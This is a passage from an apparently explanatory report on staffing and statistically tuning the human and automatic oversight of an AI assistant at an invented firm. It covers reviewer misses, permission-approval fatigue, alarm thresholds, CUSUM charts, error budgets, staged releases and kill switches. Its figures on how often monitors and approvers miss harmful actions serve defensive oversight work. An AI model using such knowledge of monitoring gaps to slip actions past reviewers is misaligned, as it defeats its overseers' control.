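Reading an assistant's log for three minutes is different from searching an image, so these percentages may not carry over. But reviewers at the invented firm also see incidents at both high and low rates. In the queue of flags, 63 per cent of cases are incidents, so reviewers expect to find them. In the random sample, only one query in 1,000 is an incident, about as rare as the rarest items in the game. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the incidents in the sample, the firm would estimate 280 a day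 instead of 400. A precise automatic check may therefore help reviewers stay attentive as well as save them time.

Approval requests create a similar problem, often called alert fatigue, in which people respond less carefully as warnings accumulate. Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's first account of the automatic check, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 account. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

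In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed.

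The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. They also did not know which behaviour the experiment was measuring, and Anthropic sells the check that did better. A mandatory approval button is still weak protection on its own. If employees at the invented firm had to approve every action and caught errors at the testers' rate, they would stop about 52 of the 380 daily incidents that involve actions. They might catch more errors involving a familiar mailing list than an unfamiliar command.

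Frequent requests also lead people to switch approvals off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that people engage more with occasional questions about the whole task than with frequent small ones.

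Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without examining it. In the invented firm's queue, a reviewer who has just seen several correct flags might confirm the next one without reading the log, and then reverse a legitimate transfer. Anthropic's experiment did not measure this, because participants decided whether to approve an agent's commands, not whether a check's flags were correct. An employer can measure it by adding known harmless cases to the queue and counting how many reviewers confirm as incidents.

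### Remedies that researchers have tested

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Making people respond more slowly or search in pairs did not help. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased the number of rare targets found, but they also increased false alarms. An employer could try the same method by starting each review session with a few known incidents and immediate feedback on each answer.

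Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attribute many misses to haste. People who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and they can catch their mistakes if they are allowed to change their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and instead attribute misses to attention drifting away from the search. An undo button for reviewers is easy to add, but it helps only those who realise that they missed something, so a reviewer whose mind had wandered would have no reason to use it.

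Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency still had more influence than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports improvements from motivation and from deliberately incorrect feedback. Giving reviewers false feedback would be hard to defend in a workplace, and they would probably stop believing it.

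Another method is to insert known cases among the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read every image. Inserted cases still let an employer measure how many incidents its reviewers miss, which is hard to learn any other way.

A second reviewer is most useful when misses are random. *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random, and that only more time and attention would reduce them. If two people each miss 30 per cent of incidents independently, together they miss 9 per cent. The reviewers have to work separately, because searching together did not help in Wolfe's tests.

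At the invented firm, the second reader only needs to read cases that the first one clears. If the first reader misses 10 per cent of the 342 incidents in the queue and correctly clears all 200 false flags, 234 cases need a second reading. That takes nearly 12 hours a day and, if the second reader is equally accurate, finds about 31 of the 34 missed incidents. The two rounds add up to 776 reviews, too many for four people. Five would be busy 97 per cent of the time, so the firm would need a sixth to keep waits short.

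### Legal limits on waiting

Some cases in the queue have legal deadlines. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A breach can be an accidental disclosure, loss or alteration of personal data, so the Lyon email would normally count. If the risk to people is high, the employer also has to inform them without undue delay.

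A backlog that grows by ten cases a day would take about six months to push waits beyond 72 hours, but a single burst could do so at once. The template in the earlier example, which fails completely one day in ten, causes 4,000 incidents on each day it fails. At its usual sensitivity, the two-stage check would send about 3,420 of them to reviewers, who clear 640 cases a day, so the last would wait more than five days.

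Lawyers may disagree about whether an employer is aware of a breach when software has flagged it but nobody has read the flag. It is safer to assume that the 72 hours begin with the flag. The invented firm could require a person to read every flag involving personal data within 24 hours, which would leave two days to find out what happened and write the notification. It should also track the age of the oldest unread flag of this kind, because the average wait can be three minutes even when one flag has waited three days.

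The EU may relax this rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, supported both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and talks will begin once Parliament's members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until any change becomes law, employers still have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

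The EU AI Act sets separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work. Deployers must assign human oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system and report serious incidents. The Act defines "serious incident" differently from this report. An assistant that only reschedules meetings is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that evaluates employees or helps decide on promotions may be.

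These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the same package, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An employer whose assistant helps decide on promotions therefore has until December 2027 to meet the Act's oversight duties, but the GDPR already applies if the assistant sends a salary sheet to the wrong people.

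## Setting thresholds for full volume

Reviewers can meet legal deadlines only if they can keep up with the number of flags. That number depends on the score at which a check flags a query, one of three kinds of threshold an employer has to set.

| Threshold | What it applies to | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | the score a check gives one query | a reviewer reads the query, or software holds the action | a score above 0.9 |
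| Alarm | a count or rate over a period | somebody looks for a common cause | more than 10 incidents in a day's random sample |
| Restriction | confirmed harm from one permission or the whole assistant | software withdraws the permission or stops the assistant | one serious incident involving outside email |

Mistakes at some of these thresholds waste far more time than at others. At the hypothetical firm, a false flag takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, while a false alarm might occupy an engineer for half a day. If each query saves an employee 30 seconds, a needless one-day shutdown wastes about 3,300 hours of employees' time. Weak evidence can therefore justify a flag, but a shutdown needs strong evidence or the prospect of very serious harm.

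### Why pilot thresholds fail

Suppose the firm's pilot team sets an alarm at 15 incidents in a five-day week. The pilot averages 7.5 incidents a week, so the count reaches 15 by chance in about one week in 100. At full volume, with 400 incidents a day, the count reaches 15 in 54 minutes. The alarm would go off in the first hour of every week, and staff would soon ignore it.

Scaling the pilot's alarm limit up in proportion to traffic makes the alarm too insensitive. The pilot's limit was 15 incidents in 7,500 weekly queries, or 0.2 per cent, which corresponds to 4,000 incidents in five days at full volume. The expected number is 2,000, so incidents could rise by 90 per cent, to 3,800, without setting off the alarm. The pilot needed a limit of twice the average because small counts vary more relative to their average. At full volume, the standard deviation is only about 45 if incidents are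 independent, so a limit of about 2,130 would give few false alarms.

A falling percentage can also hide a rise in the number of people harmed. If traffic doubles to 800,000 queries a day and the rate of unintended actions falls from 0.1 to 0.075 per cent, incidents still rise from 400 to 600 a day. An employer therefore needs the rate to detect changes in the assistant and the number of incidents to limit harm.

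Percentages are also unstable in a small pilot. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, gives the example of a system that receives ten requests an hour. One failed request produces an hourly error rate of 10 per cent, 100 times a limit of 0.1 per cent. In the invented firm's pilot, a single incident would likewise push the rate for almost any hour above a limit of 0.2 per cent.

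### Working backwards from harm

An employer can start from the amount of harm it will accept. If it tolerates H incidents of a certain kind in T days and expects N queries a day, the highest acceptable rate is

H / (N × T)

The hypothetical firm handles 2.8 million queries a week at full volume, so a limit of one serious incident a week means a rate of 1 in 2.8 million queries. The firm's rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 28 incidents a week, so it has to prevent 27 of them, or 96 per cent.

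The two-stage check has a sensitivity of 85.5 per cent. Even if it examined every action in advance and reviewers made no mistakes, about four serious incidents a week would remain. If people also had to approve every action of the kinds that can cause serious harm, and recognised 70 per cent of the errors that the check missed, about 1.2 a week would remain, slightly above the target. To meet the target, the firm would also have to improve the assistant or take away one of its riskier permissions.

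If serious incidents averaged one a week, two or more would occur in about a quarter of weeks, and four or more in about one week a year. Chance alone would therefore often trigger a restriction set at two a week, whereas four in a week would be good evidence that the rate had risen. The firm can still investigate every serious incident individually. By the rule of three, it would need 8.4 million queries without a serious incident, or 21 days at full volume, to show that it had met the target.

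### Working backwards from staff

The number of available reviewers limits how many false flags a check can produce. If reviewers can handle F flags a day, and the check has sensitivity s, the highest affordable false-positive rate is

f = (F − s × r × N) / ((1 − r) × N)

where r is the unintended-action rate. With capacity for 500 flags and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the invented firm receives 360 real flags and has room for 140 false ones. Dividing 140 by 399,600 harmless queries gives a false-positive rate of about 0.035 per cent, nearly 30 times lower than the 1 per cent that was manageable in the pilot.

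Flagging only queries with higher scores would lower the false-positive rate but also reduce sensitivity. At 70 per cent sensitivity, the firm could handle a false-positive rate of up to 0.055 per cent but would miss 120 incidents a day. The two-stage check misses only 58 and produces 542 flags, which is close to the limit.

The pilot is too small to set the cutoff score precisely. Only about ten of its 29,970 harmless queries would score above a cutoff with a 0.035 per cent false-positive rate. At full volume, a cutoff based on so few queries could produce from about 65 to 245 false flags a day. The firm should treat the cutoff as provisional and adjust it as traffic grows.

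Beyond a certain volume, adjusting the threshold is not enough. At about 556,000 queries a day, a check with 90 per cent sensitivity correctly flags 500 incidents, which fill the reviewers' day even if there are no false alarms. The firm then has to hire more reviewers, handle similar cases in groups or reduce the number of incidents.

### Telling a real rise from chance

A control chart compares each day's count with limits that the count would rarely exceed by chance alone. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average. Statisticians judge such a rule by its average run length, the average number of observations before it signals. The run should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. According to ISO's *Control charts* (2021), an international standard, normally distributed measurements from an unchanged process exceed the upper limit once in 741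 observations on average.

If the invented firm could see every incident, it would count an average of 400 a day, with a standard deviation of 20 and an upper limit of 460. If the average rose to 480, the daily count would exceed that limit on about four days in five.

Clustering makes this much harder. In the earlier example of a faulty template that employees used heavily on half of all days, the standard deviation was 201, which would put the limit at about 1,000. An increase of 80 incidents would not stand out on a chart with that much variation. ISO warns that when data come from several sources, variation between them can hide a change in the whole. It also warns that one observation may influence the next, as when an unrepaired fault causes incidents for several days. The firm could keep a separate chart for each tool, template and model version, so that normal variation in one does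 not hide a change in another. More charts produce more false alarms, however, so each would need a somewhat higher limit.

The firm sees only the incidents that its checks and reviewers find. In 4,000 random reviews a day, reviewers find an average of four incidents, with a standard deviation of two. Three standard deviations above the average is ten, so the alarm goes off at 11 or more. Chance alone causes this on about 0.3 per cent of days, or roughly once a year. But if total incidents tripled to 1,200 a day, the alarm would go off on only 65 per cent of days.

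### Acceptance sampling

The rule "review 4,000 queries and raise an alarm above ten incidents" is an example of acceptance sampling, which manufacturers use to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a statistics text, defines a plan by the number of items to inspect, n, and the largest number of defective items that still allows acceptance, c. For a large batch of which a share p is defective, the probability of acceptance is the binomial sum from the bounds for pilots with incidents, with c in place of k. Plotting this probability against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows how well the plan separates good batches from bad ones. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, works through a plan that inspects 52 items and accepts the batch if at most three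 are defective. The plan has a 99.8 per cent chance of accepting a batch in which 1 per cent of items are defective, and an 11.5 per cent chance if 12 per cent are.

For the invented firm, a batch is one day's traffic, and acceptance means that no alarm follows.

| Incidents a day | Average number found | Chance of no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 600 | 6 | 96% |
| 800 | 8 | 82% |
| 1,200 | 12 | 35% |
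| 1,600 | 16 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

The plan reliably detects only increases in incidents of about fourfold or more. If incidents doubled, the plan would take more than five days on average to raise an alarm, and about 2,000 additional incidents would occur in that time.

To design a better plan, the firm can choose two points on the curve and solve for n and c. One point sets the risk of rejecting a good batch (the producer's risk), and the other sets the risk of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk). Suppose the firm wants at most a 5 per cent chance of an alarm at 400 incidents a day and at most a 10 per cent chance of missing 800. Its reviewers would then need to check about 12,400 responses and raise an alarm if they find more than 18 incidents. This would take the present reviewers three days.

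Reviewing more of the risky queries makes it possible to detect a rise in incidents sooner. In the earlier example, 2,000 daily reviews of queries that change, send or delete something found 38 incidents on average. An alarm set to go off above 56 incidents a day would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent and would detect a doubling on the same day 99 per cent of the time.

The current international standard for this method, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts. The blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* applies the method to AI agents. It recommends that each batch contain only one kind of work, since different workflows have different error rates, and that the employer set a tolerable error rate for each kind. Its examples are 4 per cent for cosmetic problems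 in documentation and 0.1 per cent for wrong refund decisions.

The response to a rejected batch has to change, though. NIST describes inspecting every item in a rejected batch and replacing the defective ones. With batches of 10,000 items and a 3 per cent defect rate, its example plan requires an average of 753 inspections per batch instead of 52. At the invented firm, inspecting one rejected day would take 20,000 hours, and the assistant would already have sent the emails. The firm could instead search the log for queries that resemble the incidents in the sample, run a slower automatic check on the whole day and restrict the action involved until somebody finds the cause.

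### Detecting slow drift

An alarm based on one day's count ignores earlier days. If reviewers find six, seven, five, eight, six and nine incidents on successive days, no count exceeds a threshold of ten, but together they suggest that something has changed. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up such small excesses over the expected count, which ISO compares to a golfer's running score against par.

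Each day, the firm calculates

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + D_i − k)

where D_i is the number of incidents found that day and C_(i−1) is the previous day's total. The firm raises an alarm when C exceeds a fixed limit, h. Setting negative totals to zero prevents a run of good days from hiding a later increase. The reference value k lies between the usual average, μ_a, and the higher average that the firm wants to detect, μ_d:

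k = (μ_d − μ_a) / log(μ_d/μ_a)

For detecting an increase from four to six incidents found a day, k is 2/0.405, or 4.9, which rounds to 5. With h = 10, the six days above produce totals of 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 and 11, so the alarm goes off on the sixth day.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, calculates average run lengths for exactly these values. The table converts the chapter's averages into incidents at the invented firm.

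| Incidents a day | Days to alarm, daily limit of 10 | Days to alarm, CUSUM | Days to alarm, CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (no change) | 352 | 422 | 398 |
| 500 | 73 | 30 | 22 |
| 600 | 23.5 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| 700 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

If incidents rose to 600 a day, the daily limit would allow about 4,700 extra incidents before the alarm, compared with about 1,950 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM also has fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower only for large jumps, so engineers often run both. Together, they would raise a false alarm at most about once every 190 days on average.

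The head start means setting C to half of h instead of zero. This makes the chart more sensitive just after a repair, when the firm does not yet know whether the repair worked. The textbook advises against using the head start all the time because it increases false alarms. A CUSUM can also help find the cause, because the slope of the graph changes about when the incident rate changes. An engineer can compare that date with a list of model updates and new templates.

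These run lengths depend on knowing the usual average. If the firm normally has 500 incidents a day but assumes 400, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm about once a month. The pilot's range of 270 to 570 is too wide to rule out that mistake. Even a month of random reviews at full volume narrows the range only to about 330 to 480, so the firm should start with wider limits and tighten them later. It should also avoid resetting the average from recent data every month, because a slow rise in incidents would then raise the baseline too.

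### Error budgets

Alarm limits can show that something has changed, but an employer also needs to decide how much accumulated harm should stop new releases. Software engineers use an error budget for this. They set a service-level objective (SLO), such as handling 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1 per cent is the budget. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may therefore have 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds that number, the team halts all changes except urgent fixes and security updates until it meets its target again.

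An SLO of 99.9 per cent allows the invented firm's assistant 12,000 incidents in 30 days, which is how many it already has. If traffic doubled, this budget would double to 24,000. A percentage budget is reasonable for duplicate meetings, but serious incidents need a budget that doesn't grow with traffic. A budget of one a week would allow the firm four serious incidents in four weeks, and it currently has that many in a day.

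Thurgood's policy also requires a written analysis of the causes when a single outage uses more than 20 per cent of the budget. With a budget of four serious incidents, each one uses 25 per cent and would require an analysis. The policy lets a team continue other work if a different team's service caused the problem and that team has frozen its own releases. This rule is less suitable for an AI assistant, because disclosing an employee's salary does the same harm to the employee whether the employer or its model supplier caused the error. An employer should restrict the assistant in both cases.

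The faster a service uses its budget, the more urgently somebody has to respond. Google calls this speed the burn rate and recommends using several alarms at once. Suppose the invented firm sets its budget for ordinary incidents at 0.2 per cent, or 24,000 incidents in 30 days, so that normal variation does not constantly stop releases.

| Budget used | Incidents that raise the alarm | Usual number | Response |
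|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in 1 hour | 480 | 17 | call an engineer at once |
| 5% in 6 hours | 1,200 | 100 | call an engineer at once |
| 10% in 3 days | 2,400 | 1,200 | investigate on the next working day |

A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever the error rate over ten minutes exceeded the target. Google calculates that this could cause 144 alarms a day in a service that still met its monthly target. Requiring the high rate to last for an hour would avoid most of these, but it would miss a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten. Google prefers to check the error rate over a long and a short period together, such as one hour and five minutes, so the alarm stops soon after the problem does.

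The invented firm can't count incidents directly, so it would have to convert its incident limits into numbers of flags. With the two-stage check, 480 incidents produce about 410 real flags. If the faulty template failed 4,000 times during an eight-hour working day, the one-hour alarm would go off within an hour. The alarm would miss errors that the check can't recognise.

### Releasing in stages

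Changes caused roughly 70 per cent of outages at Google, according to Thurgood, and opening an assistant to thousands of new users is a large change. Releasing it to a few users at a time limits the damage and allows more time to respond. Google gives the example of a service that is allowed to fail only 0.001 per cent of the time. A faulty update that reaches all users at once uses up the month's allowance in 26 seconds, while one that reaches only 1 per cent of them takes 43 minutes.

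Under the rule of three, the firm needs to handle three times the next stage's daily query volume without a serious incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the stage will have at most one such incident a day. A pilot of 30,000 queries with no serious incidents therefore justifies a move to 10,000 queries a day, but not to 400,000.

| Next stage, queries a day | Clean queries required | Time required | Chance of passing at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 1,000,000 |
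|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 days of the pilot | 74% | 97% |
| 40,000 | 120,000 | 12 days at 10,000 | 30% | 89% |
| 120,000 | 360,000 | 9 days at 40,000 | 3% | 70% |
| 400,000 | 1,200,000 | 10 days at 120,000 | under 0.01% | 30% |

The process takes 51 days, compared with 800 days to collect the same evidence in the pilot. At the invented firm's actual rate of 1 in 100,000, a serious incident would probably interrupt the release at 10,000 or 40,000 queries a day. The firm would learn of the problem from one or two serious incidents instead of having four every day.

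Under this rule, even a much better assistant, with a rate of 1 serious incident in a million queries, has only an 18 per cent chance of passing all four stages without interruption. After one serious incident, the firm can continue at the same volume until its total number of queries reaches about 4.7 times the next stage's daily volume, as the exact bound requires. But if it has changed the assistant in response to the incident, it should start counting again, because the earlier queries came from a different system.

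Clean queries are useful evidence only if somebody would have noticed a serious incident. At 10,000 queries a day, about 500 involve actions, and reading those 500 takes 25 hours. At 120,000 queries a day, reading the ones that involve actions takes 300 hours, so the firm increasingly has to rely on automatic checks without knowing exactly how much they miss. A stage may also be too short to include some tasks. Nine days can pass without a payroll run, so the stage before payroll access expands should last at least a month.

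The firm has to recalculate its thresholds at each stage. The next table assumes 4,000 random reviews a day, capacity for 500 flags and a check with 90 per cent sensitivity.

| Queries a day | Highest affordable false-positive rate | Incidents represented by each one found | Estimated incidents when 11 are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 2.5 | about 28 |
| 40,000 | 1.2% | 10 | 110 |
| 120,000 | 0.33% | 30 | 330 |
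| 400,000 | 0.035% | 100 | 1,100 |

The check's original false-positive rate of 1 per cent is good enough until traffic reaches 40,000 queries a day, but three times too high at 120,000. The alarm limit in the random sample stays at ten at every volume, because the number of reviews and the incident rate stay the same. But 11 findings at full volume represent 40 times as many incidents as they would at 10,000 queries a day, so they need a faster response.

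### Expanding and withdrawing permissions

An employer can also authorise actions in stages, giving an AI agent little freedom at first and more as evidence of its reliability accumulates. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google does this with agents that diagnose and repair faults in its own services. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large computer services running.) Google calls the approach progressive authorisation.

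| Google's level | What the agent may do | Equivalent for the Lyon email |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing; people do the work | the employee writes and sends it |
| L1 | investigate and suggest | the assistant drafts it and the employee sends it |
| L2 | act after a person approves | the assistant sends it after approval |
| L3 | act alone in well-defined cases | the assistant sends it if all recipients are on the team |
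| L4 | plan and carry out a whole series of actions | the assistant chooses the recipients, sends it and corrects mistakes |

Moving from L2 to L3 requires the most additional evidence because a person no longer sees each action in advance. Google compares the agent's proposed repairs with repairs that human experts have confirmed. A proposal counts as correct only if every detail matches, such as the exact program and version. The agent advances after a sustained and statistically significant record of success, and only for the kinds of fault in that record. One such agent, AI Operator, currently handles minor faults alone but needs approval for critical operations.

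The paper doesn't specify the success rate that Google requires, but an employer can calculate one from how much harm it will tolerate. If the invented firm lets the assistant make 2,000 transfers a day without approval and accepts one wrong transfer a week, the error rate can be no higher than 1 in 14,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant meets that limit takes 42,000 approved transfers without an error, or 21 days at that volume. Reviewers would have to compare each transfer with the request, because approval alone is weak evidence that a transfer was correct.

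Google's agents can't carry out repairs directly. A separate system first simulates the effects of each request and checks current conditions, because a repair that is safe at night may be dangerous during peak traffic. If the risk is too high, the system automatically lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks a person. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause all actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 from every agent. These controls are outside the model, so they still work when its judgement is wrong.

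Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn against undoing a whole software release to remove one fault. If dozens of other changes have followed, returning to the old version may also remove security fixes. They recommend switching off only the faulty function. An employer can withdraw one permission and keep the rest of the assistant running. At the invented firm, the personnel department makes 2 per cent of queries but causes 90 per cent of serious incidents. Requiring approval for its changes to records would affect at most 8,000 queries a day, whereas shutting down the assistant would affect all 400,000.

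| Event at the invented firm | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| More than 10 incidents in the random sample, or a CUSUM above 10 | look for a cause and postpone new releases |
| 480 incidents in an hour, mostly from one template | switch off the template |
| A serious incident involving one tool | require approval for that tool |
| Serious incidents involving several tools, with no known cause | let the assistant answer and draft, but not act |
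| Answers reveal confidential files to the wrong employees | disconnect the files, or stop the assistant if that fails |

Software can apply the narrow restrictions without waiting for a person, because they do little harm if the alarm is false. A person with the authority to shut down the assistant should normally make that decision, and the employer should name that person and a deputy in advance. If neither responds within a fixed time, the software can block all of the assistant's actions but let it keep answering questions.

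A freeze on releases also has drawbacks. Google Cloud (2018) describes it as the standard response to a series of bad releases, but says teams may regard it as a last resort. A freeze is less effective for an assistant than for ordinary software, because employees' requests keep changing and a supplier may update the model. The employer can restore a permission once it has fixed the cause and collected new evidence, at first requiring approval for each action again.

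### Results at four volumes

The next table combines the calculations for the invented firm. It assumes one reviewer for every 136 flags a day, which keeps reviewers busy about 85 per cent of the time and avoids long queues.

| Queries a day | Incidents | Serious incidents | Flags, one stage | Reviewers, one stage | Flags, two stages | Reviewers, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
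| 40,000 | 40 | 0.4 | 436 | 3 | 54 | 1 |
| 400,000 | 400 | 4 | 4,356 | 32 | 542 | 4 |
| 800,000 | 800 | 8 | 8,712 | 64 | 1,084 | 8 |

The random sample of 4,000 queries needs another 25 reviewers at each of the three larger volumes. During the pilot, ten people can read everything. If the two-stage check runs only after actions have taken effect, repairing the 342 incidents it finds each day at full volume requires about 21 more people.

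Changing one assumption at a time by a factor of ten, at 400,000 queries a day, shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption | Incidents | Flags, one stage | Reviewers, one stage | Flags, two stages | Reviewers, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 400 | 4,356 | 32 | 542 | 4 |
| Incident rate of 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 4,036 | 30 | 234 | 2 |
| Incident rate of 1 in 100 | 4,000 | 7,560 | 56 | 3,618 | 27 |
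| First-stage false-positive rate of 0.1% | 400 | 760 | 6 | 362 | 3 |
| First-stage false-positive rate of 10% | 400 | 40,320 | 296 | 2,340 | 17 |

With a single check, the false-positive rate has by far the largest effect on staffing. Making the assistant ten times safer would only reduce the number of reviewers from 32 to 30, because nearly all the flags are false. With a two-stage check, most flags are real, so a higher incident rate increases the workload much more. Unless the check stops the action in time, the number of people harmed depends on the incident rate and the volume, whichever check the firm uses.

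The alarm limit also depends on the assumed incident rate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, reviewers find an average of 0.4 incidents a day in the random sample. Even a tenfold increase would raise that to only four, so an alarm set to go off above ten would almost never do so. A limit of two would suit that rate better. If the true rate is 1 in 100, reviewers find 40 a day, and an alarm with a limit of ten goes off every day.

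The rate of serious incidents has the least effect on staffing. If it were ten times higher but the total number of incidents stayed the same, the firm would have 40 serious incidents a day instead of four, with the same number of flags and reviewers.
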